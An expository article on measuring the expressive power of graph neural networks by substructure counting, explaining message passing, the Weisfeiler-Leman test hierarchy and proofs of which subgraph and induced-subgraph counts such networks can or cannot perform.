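# Substructure counting as a measure of the expressive power of graph neural networks

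## Graph networks and the Weisfeiler-Leman tests

A graph is a set of nodes and edges that join some pairs of them. For example, a molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and returns a prediction about it, such as the energy of a molecule. The expressive power of a type of network is the range of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting.

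In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a network's expressive power by whether it can count the copies of a small pattern, such as a triangle, in a larger graph. Chemists use certain groups of atoms as signs of how a molecule will behave, and analysts of social networks count triangles. Most of the theory compares networks with the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) tests, a family of graph algorithms that goes back to a 1968 paper by Weisfeiler and Leman. Many papers spell the second name "Lehman", although Leman preferred the shorter form, as Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*.

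### Graphs and the numbering of their nodes

Chen and colleagues consider graphs G with a set V of nodes and a set E of edges. Each node i has a feature $x_i$ (say, the chemical element of an atom) and each edge has a feature $e_{ij}$ (say, single or double bond). Edges have no direction, no node has an edge to itself, and two nodes share at most one edge. A graph without features is treated as if all its features were equal.

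Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be matched one-to-one so that matched pairs have an edge in both graphs or in neither, and matched nodes and edges have equal features. Isomorphic graphs are the same graph with its nodes listed in a different order. A computer usually stores a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row i and column j when nodes i and j share an edge. Five nodes can be numbered in 120 ways, and changing the numbering can change the table. The numbering is arbitrary, so the predicted energy of a molecule, for example, should not depend on how its atoms are numbered.

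A function f must therefore be invariant, meaning that f(G) stays the same under every renumbering of the nodes. If f outputs one value per node, it must instead be equivariant, meaning that renumbering the nodes rearranges the output values in the same way and changes nothing else. Graph neural networks have invariance built in. An ordinary neural network could take the adjacency matrix as its input, but, as Grohe (2021) points out in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, it would be hard to ensure that it learned an invariant function.

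Invariance guarantees equal outputs for isomorphic graphs. But a type of network may also give equal outputs for two non-isomorphic graphs, whatever the network's weights. If those two graphs contain different numbers of triangles, no network of that type can count triangles.

### Message passing

The most common design is the message-passing neural network, or MPNN. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, introduced it as a common form for at least eight earlier models. The network keeps a state $h_i^{(t)}$, a list of numbers, for every node i, and sets $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$ at the start. Each layer then computes a message for every node and updates the node's state:

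$$m_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big), \qquad h_i^{(t+1)} = U_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t+1)}\big).$$

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of i, the nodes that share an edge with it. The message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$ are usually small neural networks with weights that training adjusts. After T layers a readout function R turns the final states into one prediction for the whole graph:

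$$\hat{y} = R\big(\{\!\{ h_i^{(T)} : i \in V \}\!\}\big).$$

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetition does. So {{A, A, B}} and {{A, B, A}} are the same multiset, and {{A, B}} is different.

For example, suppose every node starts with the state 1, $M_t$ returns the neighbour's state, and $U_t$ returns the message. After one layer, each node's state is its degree, the number of its neighbours. A readout that adds up the states and halves the total gives the number of edges.

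The whole computation is invariant because every node uses the same functions, a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and R receives a multiset. It is also local, since after T layers the state of a node depends only on the part of the graph within T steps of it. Message passing remains the usual baseline for the theory, though many newer designs depart from it. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 architectures into seven overlapping families, some of which use global attention or assign states to objects larger than nodes.

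### The 1-WL test

The simplest Weisfeiler-Leman test, 1-WL or colour refinement, tries to show that two graphs are not isomorphic. Every node starts with a colour that stands for its feature, or with one common colour if there are no features. In each round the test recolours all nodes at once:

$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{ c^{(t)}(u) : u \in N(v) \}\!\}\big).$$

HASH assigns a unique new colour to each combination of a node's old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Two nodes therefore share a new colour only if they shared an old one and had the same number of neighbours of each old colour.

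In an example graph, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and a tail runs from node 3 through node 4 to node 5.

| Node | Neighbours | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | A | B | E |
| 2 | 1, 3 | A | B | E |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | A | C | F |
| 4 | 3, 5 | A | B | G |
| 5 | 4 | A | D | H |

Round 1 groups the nodes by degree. In round 2, node 4 gets a different colour from nodes 1 and 2 because, although all three have two neighbours, only node 4 has a neighbour coloured D. Round 3 would rename the colours without splitting any group, so the colouring is stable and the test stops. The test can never give nodes 1 and 2 different colours, since swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

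To compare two graphs, one runs the test on both with the same HASH and counts the nodes of each colour after every round. If the counts differ for any colour, the graphs are not isomorphic. Suppose the second graph is a square with a fifth node attached to one corner. Its degrees are also 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the colour counts still match after round 1. In round 2, the attached node has a neighbour of degree 3, while the end of the tail in the first graph has a neighbour of degree 2. These two nodes therefore receive different colours, which distinguishes the graphs.

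If the colours stabilise and both graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, the test is inconclusive. In the standard example, the test cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from two separate triangles. All nodes start with the same colour and have two neighbours, so they still share one colour after every round. The same happens for any two graphs with the same number of nodes in which every node has degree d, even if only one of the graphs contains triangles or only one is connected.

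Failures of this kind are rare among random graphs. In a random graph on n nodes, all nodes have different colours after two rounds with probability above $1 - n^{-1/7}$, a 1980 result of Babai and co-workers cited in the survey by Morris and colleagues. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for another measure of expressive power, since any model as strong as 1-WL can tell almost all random graphs apart but can still fail to detect a triangle.

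### The ceiling on message passing

The update rule of 1-WL has the same form as a message-passing layer, with colours in place of states. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) independently proved that if 1-WL cannot distinguish two graphs, no message-passing network can.

Grohe proves by induction on the number of layers that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds have the same state after t layers. This holds at t = 0 because colours and states both start from the node features. Now suppose it holds for t, and let two nodes have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the definition of HASH, they had the same colour after t rounds, and their neighbours' colours formed the same multiset. By the assumption, the two nodes then have the same state after t layers, and their neighbours'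 states form the same multiset. The next layer applies the same functions to the same inputs, so it produces the same state for both nodes. The argument holds for any such functions, so wider layers, better training or a different choice of $M_t$ and $U_t$ cannot make the network distinguish nodes that the colouring does not. More layers do not help either once the colouring is stable.

Can a network reach the ceiling? Xu and colleagues proved that it can if the functions that combine states are injective, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Not every way of pooling the neighbours has this property. Compare a node that has one red and one blue neighbour with a node that has two of each. The mean of the neighbours' states is the same in both cases, and so is the maximum. The sum is different. With a suitable encoding of the colours, a sum can record a whole multiset,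 and Grohe's version of the proof does this with the digits of a number. If no node has more than nine neighbours, encode red as 0.1, blue as 0.01 and green as 0.001. A total of 0.201 can then only mean two red neighbours, no blue one and one green one. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues follows this idea:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(t)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t)}\Big),$$

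where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and the number ε serves to keep the node's own state distinguishable from those of its neighbours.

The upper bound on expressive power holds for all graphs, but the construction that reaches it works only up to a fixed graph size, and a larger limit may require a different network. According to Grohe, the proof by Xu and colleagues may need a network of exponential size, while the one in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* needs only polynomial size. Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist.

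### The k-WL tests

For $k \ge 2$, the stronger k-WL test colours every k-tuple $s = (i_1, \dots, i_k)$ of nodes instead of single nodes. A k-tuple is an ordered list of k nodes in which the same node may appear more than once. Chen and colleagues define the test as follows.

1. Initial colours. Two tuples start with the same colour if they have the same isomorphism type. This means that they repeat a node in the same positions, that the nodes in corresponding positions have equal features, and that edges run between the same positions and have equal features.
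2. Replacement. For each position p from 1 to k, take the n tuples that result from putting each node of the graph, in turn, into position p of s and leaving the other entries alone. Collect their current colours in a multiset $C_p(s)$. This gives k multisets, one for each position.
3. Update. The new colour of s is a HASH of its old colour and the list $(C_1(s), \dots, C_k(s))$.
4. Stopping. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on both graphs. If the multisets of all tuple colours ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If a round splits no group of equally coloured tuples, stop without a verdict.

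The rule uses edges only through the initial colours. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* that it is therefore useless for k = 1, because replacing the only entry by every node in turn gives all nodes the same multiset, and no colour ever splits. The name 1-WL therefore refers to colour refinement, which has a separate rule about neighbours.

For k = 2 and a graph without features, the initial colour of a pair (u, v) is "same" if u = v, "edge" if the two nodes share an edge, and "none" otherwise. Both the six-cycle and the two triangles have 36 pairs, of which 6 are "same", 12 are "edge" and 18 are "none". In both graphs, replacing one entry of any pair by each of the six nodes in turn gives a multiset of one "same", two "edge" and three "none". So 2-WL cannot distinguish the two graphs, and neither can 1-WL.

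1-WL and 2-WL always distinguish the same graphs. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) explains that, in each round, 2-WL in effect runs 1-WL separately on the two entries of the pair. Replacing v in (u, v) by every node w gives a multiset of colours for the pairs (u, w), which records how many neighbours u has and, in later rounds, their colours. Replacing u does the same for v. Neither multiset records whether a neighbour of u is also a neighbour of v. Unlike single nodes, pairs have a natural place for edge features, and Chen and colleagues used this to extend the upper bound on message-passing networks to graphs with such features. No message-passing network can distinguish two of these graphs if 2-WL cannot.

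### The folklore version, k-FWL

The folklore test, k-FWL, also colours k-tuples and starts from the same initial colours, but it differs in step 2. For each node w, k-FWL substitutes w into each of the k positions in turn and keeps the k resulting colours together as one ordered list. The update uses the multiset of these n lists. The k-WL test uses the same colours but groups them into one multiset per position, which does not record which colours came from the same w.

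2-FWL distinguishes the six-cycle from the two triangles. For a pair (u, v) of adjacent nodes, it records the colours of (w, v) and (u, w) together for each of the six nodes w.

| Colour of (w, v), colour of (u, w) | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| edge, same | 1 | 1 |
| same, edge | 1 | 1 |
| edge, edge | 1 | 0 |
| edge, none | 0 | 1 |
| none, edge | 0 | 1 |
| none, none | 3 | 2 |

The row "edge, edge" counts the nodes adjacent to both u and v, which complete a triangle. The two graphs have different counts in this row, so 2-FWL separates them in its first round. 2-WL ignores the pairing and uses only separate tallies of the first colours and the second colours. In both graphs, each tally is one "same", two "edge" and three "none".

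### Converting between the two versions

The k-WL test discards the information about which colours come from the same inserted node w. The (k+1)-WL test can keep it because a tuple of k + 1 nodes has room for both the k original nodes and w. For every k ≥ 1, k-FWL and (k+1)-WL distinguish exactly the same graphs, where 1-FWL stands for colour refinement.

Grohe also compares k-FWL and (k+1)-WL round by round. Within t rounds, (k+1)-WL distinguishes everything that k-FWL does, but k-FWL may need one more round to distinguish everything that (k+1)-WL does. In the running example, the two triangles contain triples of mutually adjacent nodes and the six-cycle does not, so 3-WL separates the graphs by its initial colours, while 2-FWL needs one round of recolouring.

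Papers use "k-WL" for both versions of the test. Lanzinger and Barceló (2023), in *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, write "kWL" for the folklore test, as does Grohe, who calls the version of Chen and colleagues "oblivious" WL because it discards the context of each replacement. *WL meet VC* (2023) uses "k-WL" for the oblivious test and describes this as the custom in graph learning, but the custom is far from universal. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (2026) uses "k-WL" for the folklore test and "k-OWL" for the oblivious one, and *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs* (2026) introduces both versions. In the sections below, k-WL always means the oblivious version and k-FWL the folklore version.

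| k-WL (Chen and colleagues) | k-FWL | Name in Lanzinger and Barceló |
|---|---|---|
| 1-WL and 2-WL | 1-FWL | 1WL |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 2WL |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 3WL |

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that each test in the first column from 3-WL upwards distinguishes some pairs of graphs that the previous test does not. A well-known pair that 3-WL fails to distinguish is the Shrikhande graph and the line graph of $K_{4,4}$, both on 16 nodes. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours, and any two nodes have exactly two neighbours in common, whether or not they share an edge. In the numbering of Grohe's paper, this is a failure of "2-WL".

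The number of k-tuples grows as $n^k$. A graph with 100 nodes has 10,000 pairs, a million triples and 100 million quadruples. The folklore version needs less memory for the same strength, since 2-FWL matches 3-WL but stores colours only for pairs. Even so, the best general bound on the running time of k-FWL that the survey by Morris and colleagues cites is of order $k^2 n^{k+1} \log n$. Neural networks modelled on these tests have the same problem with scaling. Maron and colleagues considered networks that store an entry for every k-tuple impractical beyond k = 2, and built one that reaches the strength of 3-WL using only pairs. It multiplies matrices, which combines the entries for (u, w) and (w, v) for each w, as 2-FWL does.

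## What it means for a network to count a pattern

Message-passing networks look almost perfect when judged by isomorphism testing, because 1-WL fails on so few graphs. Chen and colleagues warned that this could make the search for stronger networks seem unnecessary. They also doubted that deciding isomorphism has much to do with the tasks people use graph networks for.

### How rarely 1-WL fails

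*Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) proves its theorem by analysing a naive procedure on random graphs, in which each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 1/2. The procedure starts with the r nodes of highest degree, where r is about $3\log_2 n$ (29 for a graph with 1,000 nodes). In almost all graphs these nodes have r different degrees, so their degrees identify them. Every other node then gets a code of r binary digits, one for each top node, showing whether the two share an edge. There are roughly $n^3$ possible codes and fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of these other nodes, so the chance that at least one pair shares a code is of order 1/n.

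Two rounds of 1-WL collect at least this much information. Once every node has its own colour, the colours serve as a numbering of the nodes. One more round records which colours are adjacent. This gives the whole adjacency matrix, so 1-WL distinguishes the graph from every other. *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) also reports a theorem of Babai and Kučera that, after three rounds, the chance that two nodes still share a colour is exponentially small in n.

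The graph does not have to be random from the start. *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (Anastos, Kwan and Moore, 2024) shows that after on the order of $n \log n$ edges are randomly added to or deleted from any graph with $n$ nodes, 1-WL gives every node its own colour with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. This holds even if the original graph is regular, in which case 1-WL cannot tell any nodes apart before the change.

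1-WL also does well on the graphs in common datasets, which are not random. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran it on 11 standard datasets, and one round was enough to separate all non-isomorphic graphs in eight of them. The outlier was MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, where 1-WL identified 32% of the distinct graphs after one round and 96% after three. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, found that 1-WL separates effectively all non-isomorphic graphs in many benchmarks. They also surveyed 18 practitioners, 13 of whom defined expressive power as the ability to distinguish non-isomorphic graphs. By that definition, there is almost no room for a stronger network to improve on 1-WL in most benchmarks.

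### Why patterns

Several sciences have long counted small patterns. *A Survey on Subgraph Counting* (Ribeiro, Paredes and colleagues, 2019) reports that social scientists were using the triad census, a tally of the patterns among three people, as early as the 1970s. Biologists compare the counts in a gene-regulation network with those in random networks with the same degrees, and they call a pattern a motif if it is much more frequent than expected by chance. A well-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A regulates B and both regulate C. Chemists use substructure counts to compute how similar two molecules are, and *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) notes that rings of different sizes affect a compound's stability.

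Not every task depends on counting patterns. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that for many node classification problems, the bottleneck is the data or the tendency of node states to become alike after many layers. For molecular properties that depend on the number of rings, however, the obstacle is the limit of 1-WL.

Chen and colleagues also considered judging networks by the functions they can approximate. They had proved in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (2019) that a class of networks can distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs exactly when it can approximate every invariant function. But the known designs with this property are impractical because they need arrays whose number of dimensions grows with the size of the graph. If a class lacks the property, the theorem implies that it cannot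 approximate some invariant function, but does not identify which one. Pattern counts are specific functions that people already want to compute, so a failure to count a pattern is easier to interpret.

### Two kinds of count

A subgraph of G consists of some of its nodes and some of the edges between those nodes. An induced subgraph consists of some of the nodes and all the edges that G has between them. Let H be the pattern, a small graph that may have features on its nodes and edges. Chen and colleagues define two counts:

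$$C_S(G,H) = \text{the number of subgraphs of } G \text{ isomorphic to } H,$$

$$C_I(G,H) = \text{the number of induced subgraphs of } G \text{ isomorphic to } H.$$

$C_S$ is the subgraph-count and $C_I$ the induced-subgraph-count. Early versions of the paper call $C_S$ the "containment-count" and $C_I$ the "matching-count", and other papers still use a mixture of names. Since every induced subgraph is also a subgraph, $C_I$ is never larger than $C_S$. Features have to match as well, so if H is a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen, a carbon with a single bond to an oxygen does not count.

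Suppose a graph consists of a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3, with node 4 attached to node 3. If H is a path on three nodes, the graph contains five copies of H. A path read backwards has the same edges, so it is the same subgraph and counts once.

| Path | Do its end nodes share an edge in G? | Induced? |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1–3 | yes | no |
| 1–2–3 | yes | no |
| 1–3–2 | yes | no |
| 1–3–4 | no | yes |
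| 2–3–4 | no | yes |

The subgraph-count is therefore 5 and the induced-subgraph-count is 2. The first three paths all use nodes 1, 2 and 3. They are different subgraphs because each leaves out a different edge of the triangle. But the only induced subgraph on those nodes is the triangle, which is not a path.

### Converting one count into the other

For three-node paths, a short formula connects the two counts. Every such path has one middle node v, and its ends are two of v's neighbours. If v has degree $d_v$, there are $\binom{d_v}{2} = d_v(d_v-1)/2$ ways to choose them, and adding this up over all nodes gives the subgraph-count. A path fails to be induced exactly when its ends share an edge, in which case its three nodes form a triangle. Each triangle contains three of these paths, one for each choice of middle node. Hence

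$$\text{induced three-node paths} = \sum_{v \in V} \binom{d_v}{2} - 3 \times \text{triangles}.$$

In the example the degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5. Subtracting 3 for the single triangle leaves 2.

Of the two terms on the right, a message-passing network can compute the sum but not the number of triangles. For the sum, one layer is enough to find the degrees, and the readout can add up $d_v(d_v-1)/2$. The six-cycle and the two separate triangles both have a subgraph-count of 6, because each graph has six nodes of degree 2, but their induced-subgraph-counts are 6 and 0, respectively.

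Similar conversions exist for larger patterns. Pinar, Seshadhri and Vishal (2016), in *ESCAPE*, use an invertible linear transformation between the two kinds of count for all patterns on five nodes. A four-node case shows where the coefficients come from. A four-cycle with one diagonal contains one four-cycle as a subgraph, and four nodes that are all adjacent to each other contain three. The subgraph-count of the four-cycle is therefore the number of induced four-cycles, plus the number of induced four-cycles with one diagonal, plus three times the number of complete four-node graphs. Solving for the induced count gives

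$$C_I(G, \text{4-cycle}) = C_S(G, \text{4-cycle}) - C_S(G, \text{4-cycle with diagonal}) + 3\,C_S(G, K_4),$$

where $K_4$ is the complete graph on four nodes.

Knowing one kind of count for all patterns of a given size is thus enough to calculate the other kind. A network that can count only some of these patterns may be unable to do this, because the calculation also uses the counts of patterns with additional edges. It therefore has to be clear which kind of count a result is about, except when the pattern is a complete graph, such as a triangle. No edge can be added to a complete graph, so its two counts are always equal.

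### The criterion

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a set of graphs and $\mathcal{F}$ a family of functions on it, such as all the functions that message-passing networks compute for any number of layers and any weights. Under Definition 2.1 of Chen and colleagues, $\mathcal{F}$ can perform the subgraph-count of H on $\mathcal{G}$ if, for all graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ in $\mathcal{G}$,

$$C_S(G_1,H) \ne C_S(G_2,H) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(G_1) \ne f(G_2) \ \text{ for some } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

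The definition for the induced-subgraph-count is the same with $C_I$ in place of $C_S$.

No function in $\mathcal{F}$ has to output the count, and different functions may distinguish different pairs of graphs. This notion of counting makes negative results easy to prove, although it seems weak. It is enough to find one pair of graphs with different counts to which every function in the family gives equal outputs. For example, message-passing networks give equal outputs for the six-cycle and the two triangles, so they cannot count triangles on any set that contains both graphs. A positive result has to cover every pair with different counts.

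The definition also applies to the Weisfeiler-Leman tests, which compare two graphs and don't output a number. A test can count a pattern if it distinguishes every two graphs that contain the pattern a different number of times. For patterns with at most k nodes, one can also compute the exact count from the colours of k-WL.

Huang and colleagues later used the criterion with little change, as did *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023). *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) credits Chen and colleagues with introducing the problem of counting subgraphs with graph networks.

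### Why distinguishing graphs amounts to counting

A more natural requirement would be that the family can approximate the count, meaning that for every ε > 0, some function in $\mathcal{F}$ comes within ε of the true count on all graphs in $\mathcal{G}$. Chen and colleagues found this requirement hard to work with for particular networks, so they proved it equivalent to the pairwise criterion when $\mathcal{G}$ is finite. The set is finite if, for example, no graph has more than 50 nodes and all features come from a fixed finite list.

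One direction holds because counts are whole numbers, so two different counts differ by at least 1. If f differs from the true count by less than 1/2 on both graphs, its outputs on them must differ.

For the other direction, suppose $\mathcal{F}$ distinguishes all pairs of graphs with different counts.

1. For each such pair, choose one function in $\mathcal{F}$ that gives the two graphs different outputs. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains N graphs, this takes at most N(N − 1)/2 functions, $f_1, \dots, f_d$.
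2. Put the outputs for each graph into a list $(f_1(G), \dots, f_d(G))$. Two graphs with different counts have different lists, because at least one entry differs. The list therefore determines the count, which means that some function h turns the list of every graph in $\mathcal{G}$ into its count.
3. Since $\mathcal{G}$ is finite, h has to be correct on only finitely many lists. A feed-forward neural network, the ordinary kind that takes a list of numbers as input, can approximate such a function as closely as desired.

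Suppose $\mathcal{G}$ has three graphs, with 0, 1 and 2 triangles. Let $f_1$ output 0, 5, 0 on them and let $f_2$ output 0, 0, 4. Neither function distinguishes all three graphs, so neither counts triangles. But the pairs $(f_1, f_2)$ are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 4), which are all different, and $h(a,b) = a/5 + b/2$ maps them to the triangle counts 0, 1 and 2.

Strictly speaking, the proof yields a function from a larger family, in which a feed-forward network processes the outputs of several members of $\mathcal{F}$. For message-passing networks this makes no difference, because one network with longer node states can compute the same outputs as several networks, and its readout can include the feed-forward network. Chen and colleagues note that the same holds for k-IGNs, the invariant graph networks that operate on arrays indexed by k-tuples of nodes.

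### Infinite families, network size and training

The proof fails if $\mathcal{G}$ is infinite, because step 1 may then require infinitely many functions. A family can satisfy the pairwise criterion on the set of all graphs even if none of its members approximates the count on graphs of every size. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin, 2026) studies which conditions on the numbers of labelled nodes networks can check over whole classes of graphs. One such condition is that the number of red nodes times the number of blue nodes is at most 100. The paper proves that message-passing networks that take averages can check such conditions for the graph as a whole, under mild assumptions such as the presence of one specially marked node. For conditions on a node's neighbours, its results require either that the networks also take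 sums or maxima, or that all nodes in the graph have the same degree.

Even for a finite set, the criterion does not limit the network's size. Ribeiro and colleagues count 11,117 different connected graphs on eight nodes, which form about 62 million pairs. The proof's bound is one function per pair. This is usually far too high, because one function often separates many pairs, but the proof provides no better bound. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Loukas showing that graph networks lose power when their depth and width are limited.

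The criterion also does not address learning. The function h in the proof may be only a lookup table for the graphs in $\mathcal{G}$. There is no guarantee that training would find the right weights, or that a network fitted to some graphs would count correctly on others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and add that their results concern the worst case and cannot predict average performance.

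This last limitation weakens their argument against isomorphism testing. For large n, 1-WL gives every node its own colour in almost all n-node graphs. Message-passing networks can distinguish any two non-isomorphic graphs of this kind, so by Definition 2.1 they can count every pattern on the set of such graphs, including triangles. The pairs on which they fail at counting come from the same rare exceptions as the pairs on which they fail at isomorphism testing. The counting criterion is still more useful, because it identifies particular functions that researchers can test on ordinary graphs. Chen and colleagues trained message-passing networks to count triangles in random graphs, and the errors were large there too.

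### Counts for graphs and counts for nodes

So far each graph has had one count, but many uses require a count for every node, such as the number of six-atom rings that contain a given atom. Huang and colleagues define node-level counting in the same way, with pairs of nodes in place of pairs of graphs. The family now consists of functions $f(i, G)$ that return a value for node $i$ of graph $G$, such as the node's final state in a message-passing network. The family can count $H$ at node level if, whenever node $i_1$ of $G_1$ and node $i_2$ of $G_2$ have different counts of $H$, some function in the family gives them different values. The two nodes may belong to the same graph.

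For many patterns, a node-level count also has to specify the node's position in the pattern. In a three-node path, the two ends are equivalent, since reversing the path swaps them, but the middle is different. Ribeiro and colleagues call each class of equivalent positions an orbit. The 21 connected patterns on five nodes have 58 orbits in total. Biologists list how often a protein occurs in each orbit and use these lists to match proteins from different networks. *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) likewise treats each orbit as a separate node-level count.

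For the triangle with an extra node attached, the node-level subgraph-counts are as follows.

| Node | Triangles | Three-node paths, node in the middle | Three-node paths, node at an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Each total is a multiple of the graph-level count. A triangle has three nodes, so the total of 3 means one triangle. A path has one middle node and two end nodes, so the totals of 5 and 10 both mean five paths. A network that can compute the node-level counts can therefore obtain the graph-level count by adding them and dividing by a constant.

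A network can count a pattern at graph level without being able to count it at node level. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain a single graph, made up of a triangle and a separate four-cycle. A message-passing network can count its triangles at graph level by always outputting 1. It fails at node level because all seven nodes have degree 2 and so have the same state after every layer, although only three of them belong to a triangle.

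## What 1-WL, 2-WL and message-passing networks can count

Message-passing networks, 1-WL and 2-WL cannot perform the induced-subgraph-count of any pattern with three or more nodes. They can perform the subgraph-count of every star, a pattern whose only edges join one centre to each of several leaves. If nodes and edges have no labels, these methods can count almost no other patterns.

### Two triangles and a six-cycle

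In both the six-cycle and the two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, so all nodes keep the same colour under 1-WL and no message-passing network can distinguish the two graphs. Such networks therefore cannot count triangles or any other pattern whose count differs between the two graphs.

| Pattern | Kind of count | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | either | 2 | 0 |
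| Three-node path | induced | 0 | 6 |
| Four-node path | subgraph | 0 | 6 |
| Three disjoint edges | subgraph | 0 | 2 |
| Three-node path (a star with two leaves) | subgraph | 6 | 6 |
| Two disjoint edges | subgraph | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, each pair of disjoint edges in the two triangles has one edge from each triangle, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. In the six-cycle, each of the six edges is disjoint from three others, which makes 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. A network can count both of these patterns, although equal counts in one pair of graphs do not prove it.

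The same two graphs rule out induced counts of every unlabelled three-node pattern. Each graph has six nodes, which form 20 sets of three, and each set induces one of four possible subgraphs.

| Induced subgraph on three nodes | Two triangles | Six-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 0 |
| Path | 0 | 6 |
| One edge and a separate node | 18 | 12 |
| No edges | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The counts differ in every row except the total. Message-passing networks can, however, count both two-node patterns, because they can count edges, and the number of non-adjacent pairs in a graph with n nodes is n(n − 1)/2 minus the number of edges.

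*Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2025) uses the universal cover, a tree made by unrolling a graph from a chosen node, to describe what 1-WL detects. The tree contains every walk from that node that never turns straight back, with a new tree node for each step, even when the walk revisits a node of the graph. A triangle and a six-cycle both unroll into an endless path, because a walk can start in two directions and then has only one way to continue. Two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when their trees agree to depth ℓ, so 1-WL cannot detect that the walk returns to its start after three steps in the triangle and after six in the six-cycle.

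### The same construction for larger patterns

Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that 2-WL cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For each pattern H, they construct a pair of graphs. In the first case, H is not a complete graph, so it has two nodes a and b with no edge between them.

1. Take two copies of H, and write a′ and b′ for the nodes of the second copy that correspond to a and b.
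2. To make the graph $G_1$, add the missing edge inside each copy: a–b and a′–b′.
3. To make the graph $G_2$, start again from the two copies and add the edges across them: a–b′ and a′–b.

If edges have features, all the added edges get the same feature. When H is the three-node path, $G_1$ is the pair of triangles and $G_2$ is the six-cycle.

$G_1$ contains no induced copy of H. Each half of $G_1$ is a copy of H with one extra edge, so neither half induces H. Any other set with as many nodes as H includes nodes from both halves. No edge joins the halves, so such a set induces a disconnected subgraph, while H is connected. $G_2$ contains at least two induced copies of H, because its added edges run only between the two copies and so do not change the subgraph induced on either one.

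A complete graph with m nodes has no missing edge, so the construction must start differently. The first graph consists of two separate copies of the complete graph, so it contains the pattern twice. The second graph is made from two such copies by replacing the edges a–b and a′–b′ with a–b′ and a′–b. It doesn't contain the pattern. Neither half is complete any more, and a complete graph on m ≥ 3 nodes cannot use nodes from both halves, because two of its nodes in one half would then share a neighbour in the other, and each node has at most one neighbour in the other half. The three steps produce the same two graphs for the complete graph with one edge missing, so no separate proof is needed that 2-WL fails to distinguish them.

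To see why 1-WL fails to distinguish $G_1$ from $G_2$, let H⁺ be the pattern with the edge a–b added. Each node of H⁺ corresponds to two nodes in $G_1$ and two in $G_2$, one in each copy. In both graphs, a node's neighbours correspond one-to-one to the neighbours of its corresponding node in H⁺. For example, the node a has its old neighbours plus b in $G_1$ or b′ in $G_2$. All nodes that correspond to the same node of H⁺ start with the same colour. If all such nodes still share a colour after some round, they have the same multiset of neighbours' colours, so they also share a colour after the next round. Every colour therefore occurs equally often in the two graphs.

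A star with three leaves shows the difference between the two kinds of count. If a and b are two of its leaves, then $G_1$ consists of two triangles, each with an extra node attached, and $G_2$ is a six-cycle with an extra node attached to each of two opposite nodes.

| Pattern | Kind of count | $G_1$ | $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with three leaves | subgraph | 2 | 2 |
| Star with three leaves | induced | 0 | 2 |
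| Three-node path | subgraph | 10 | 10 |
| Three-node path | induced | 4 | 10 |

Both graphs have two nodes of degree 3, and each is the centre of one star. In $G_1$, two leaves of each star share an edge, so neither star is an induced subgraph.

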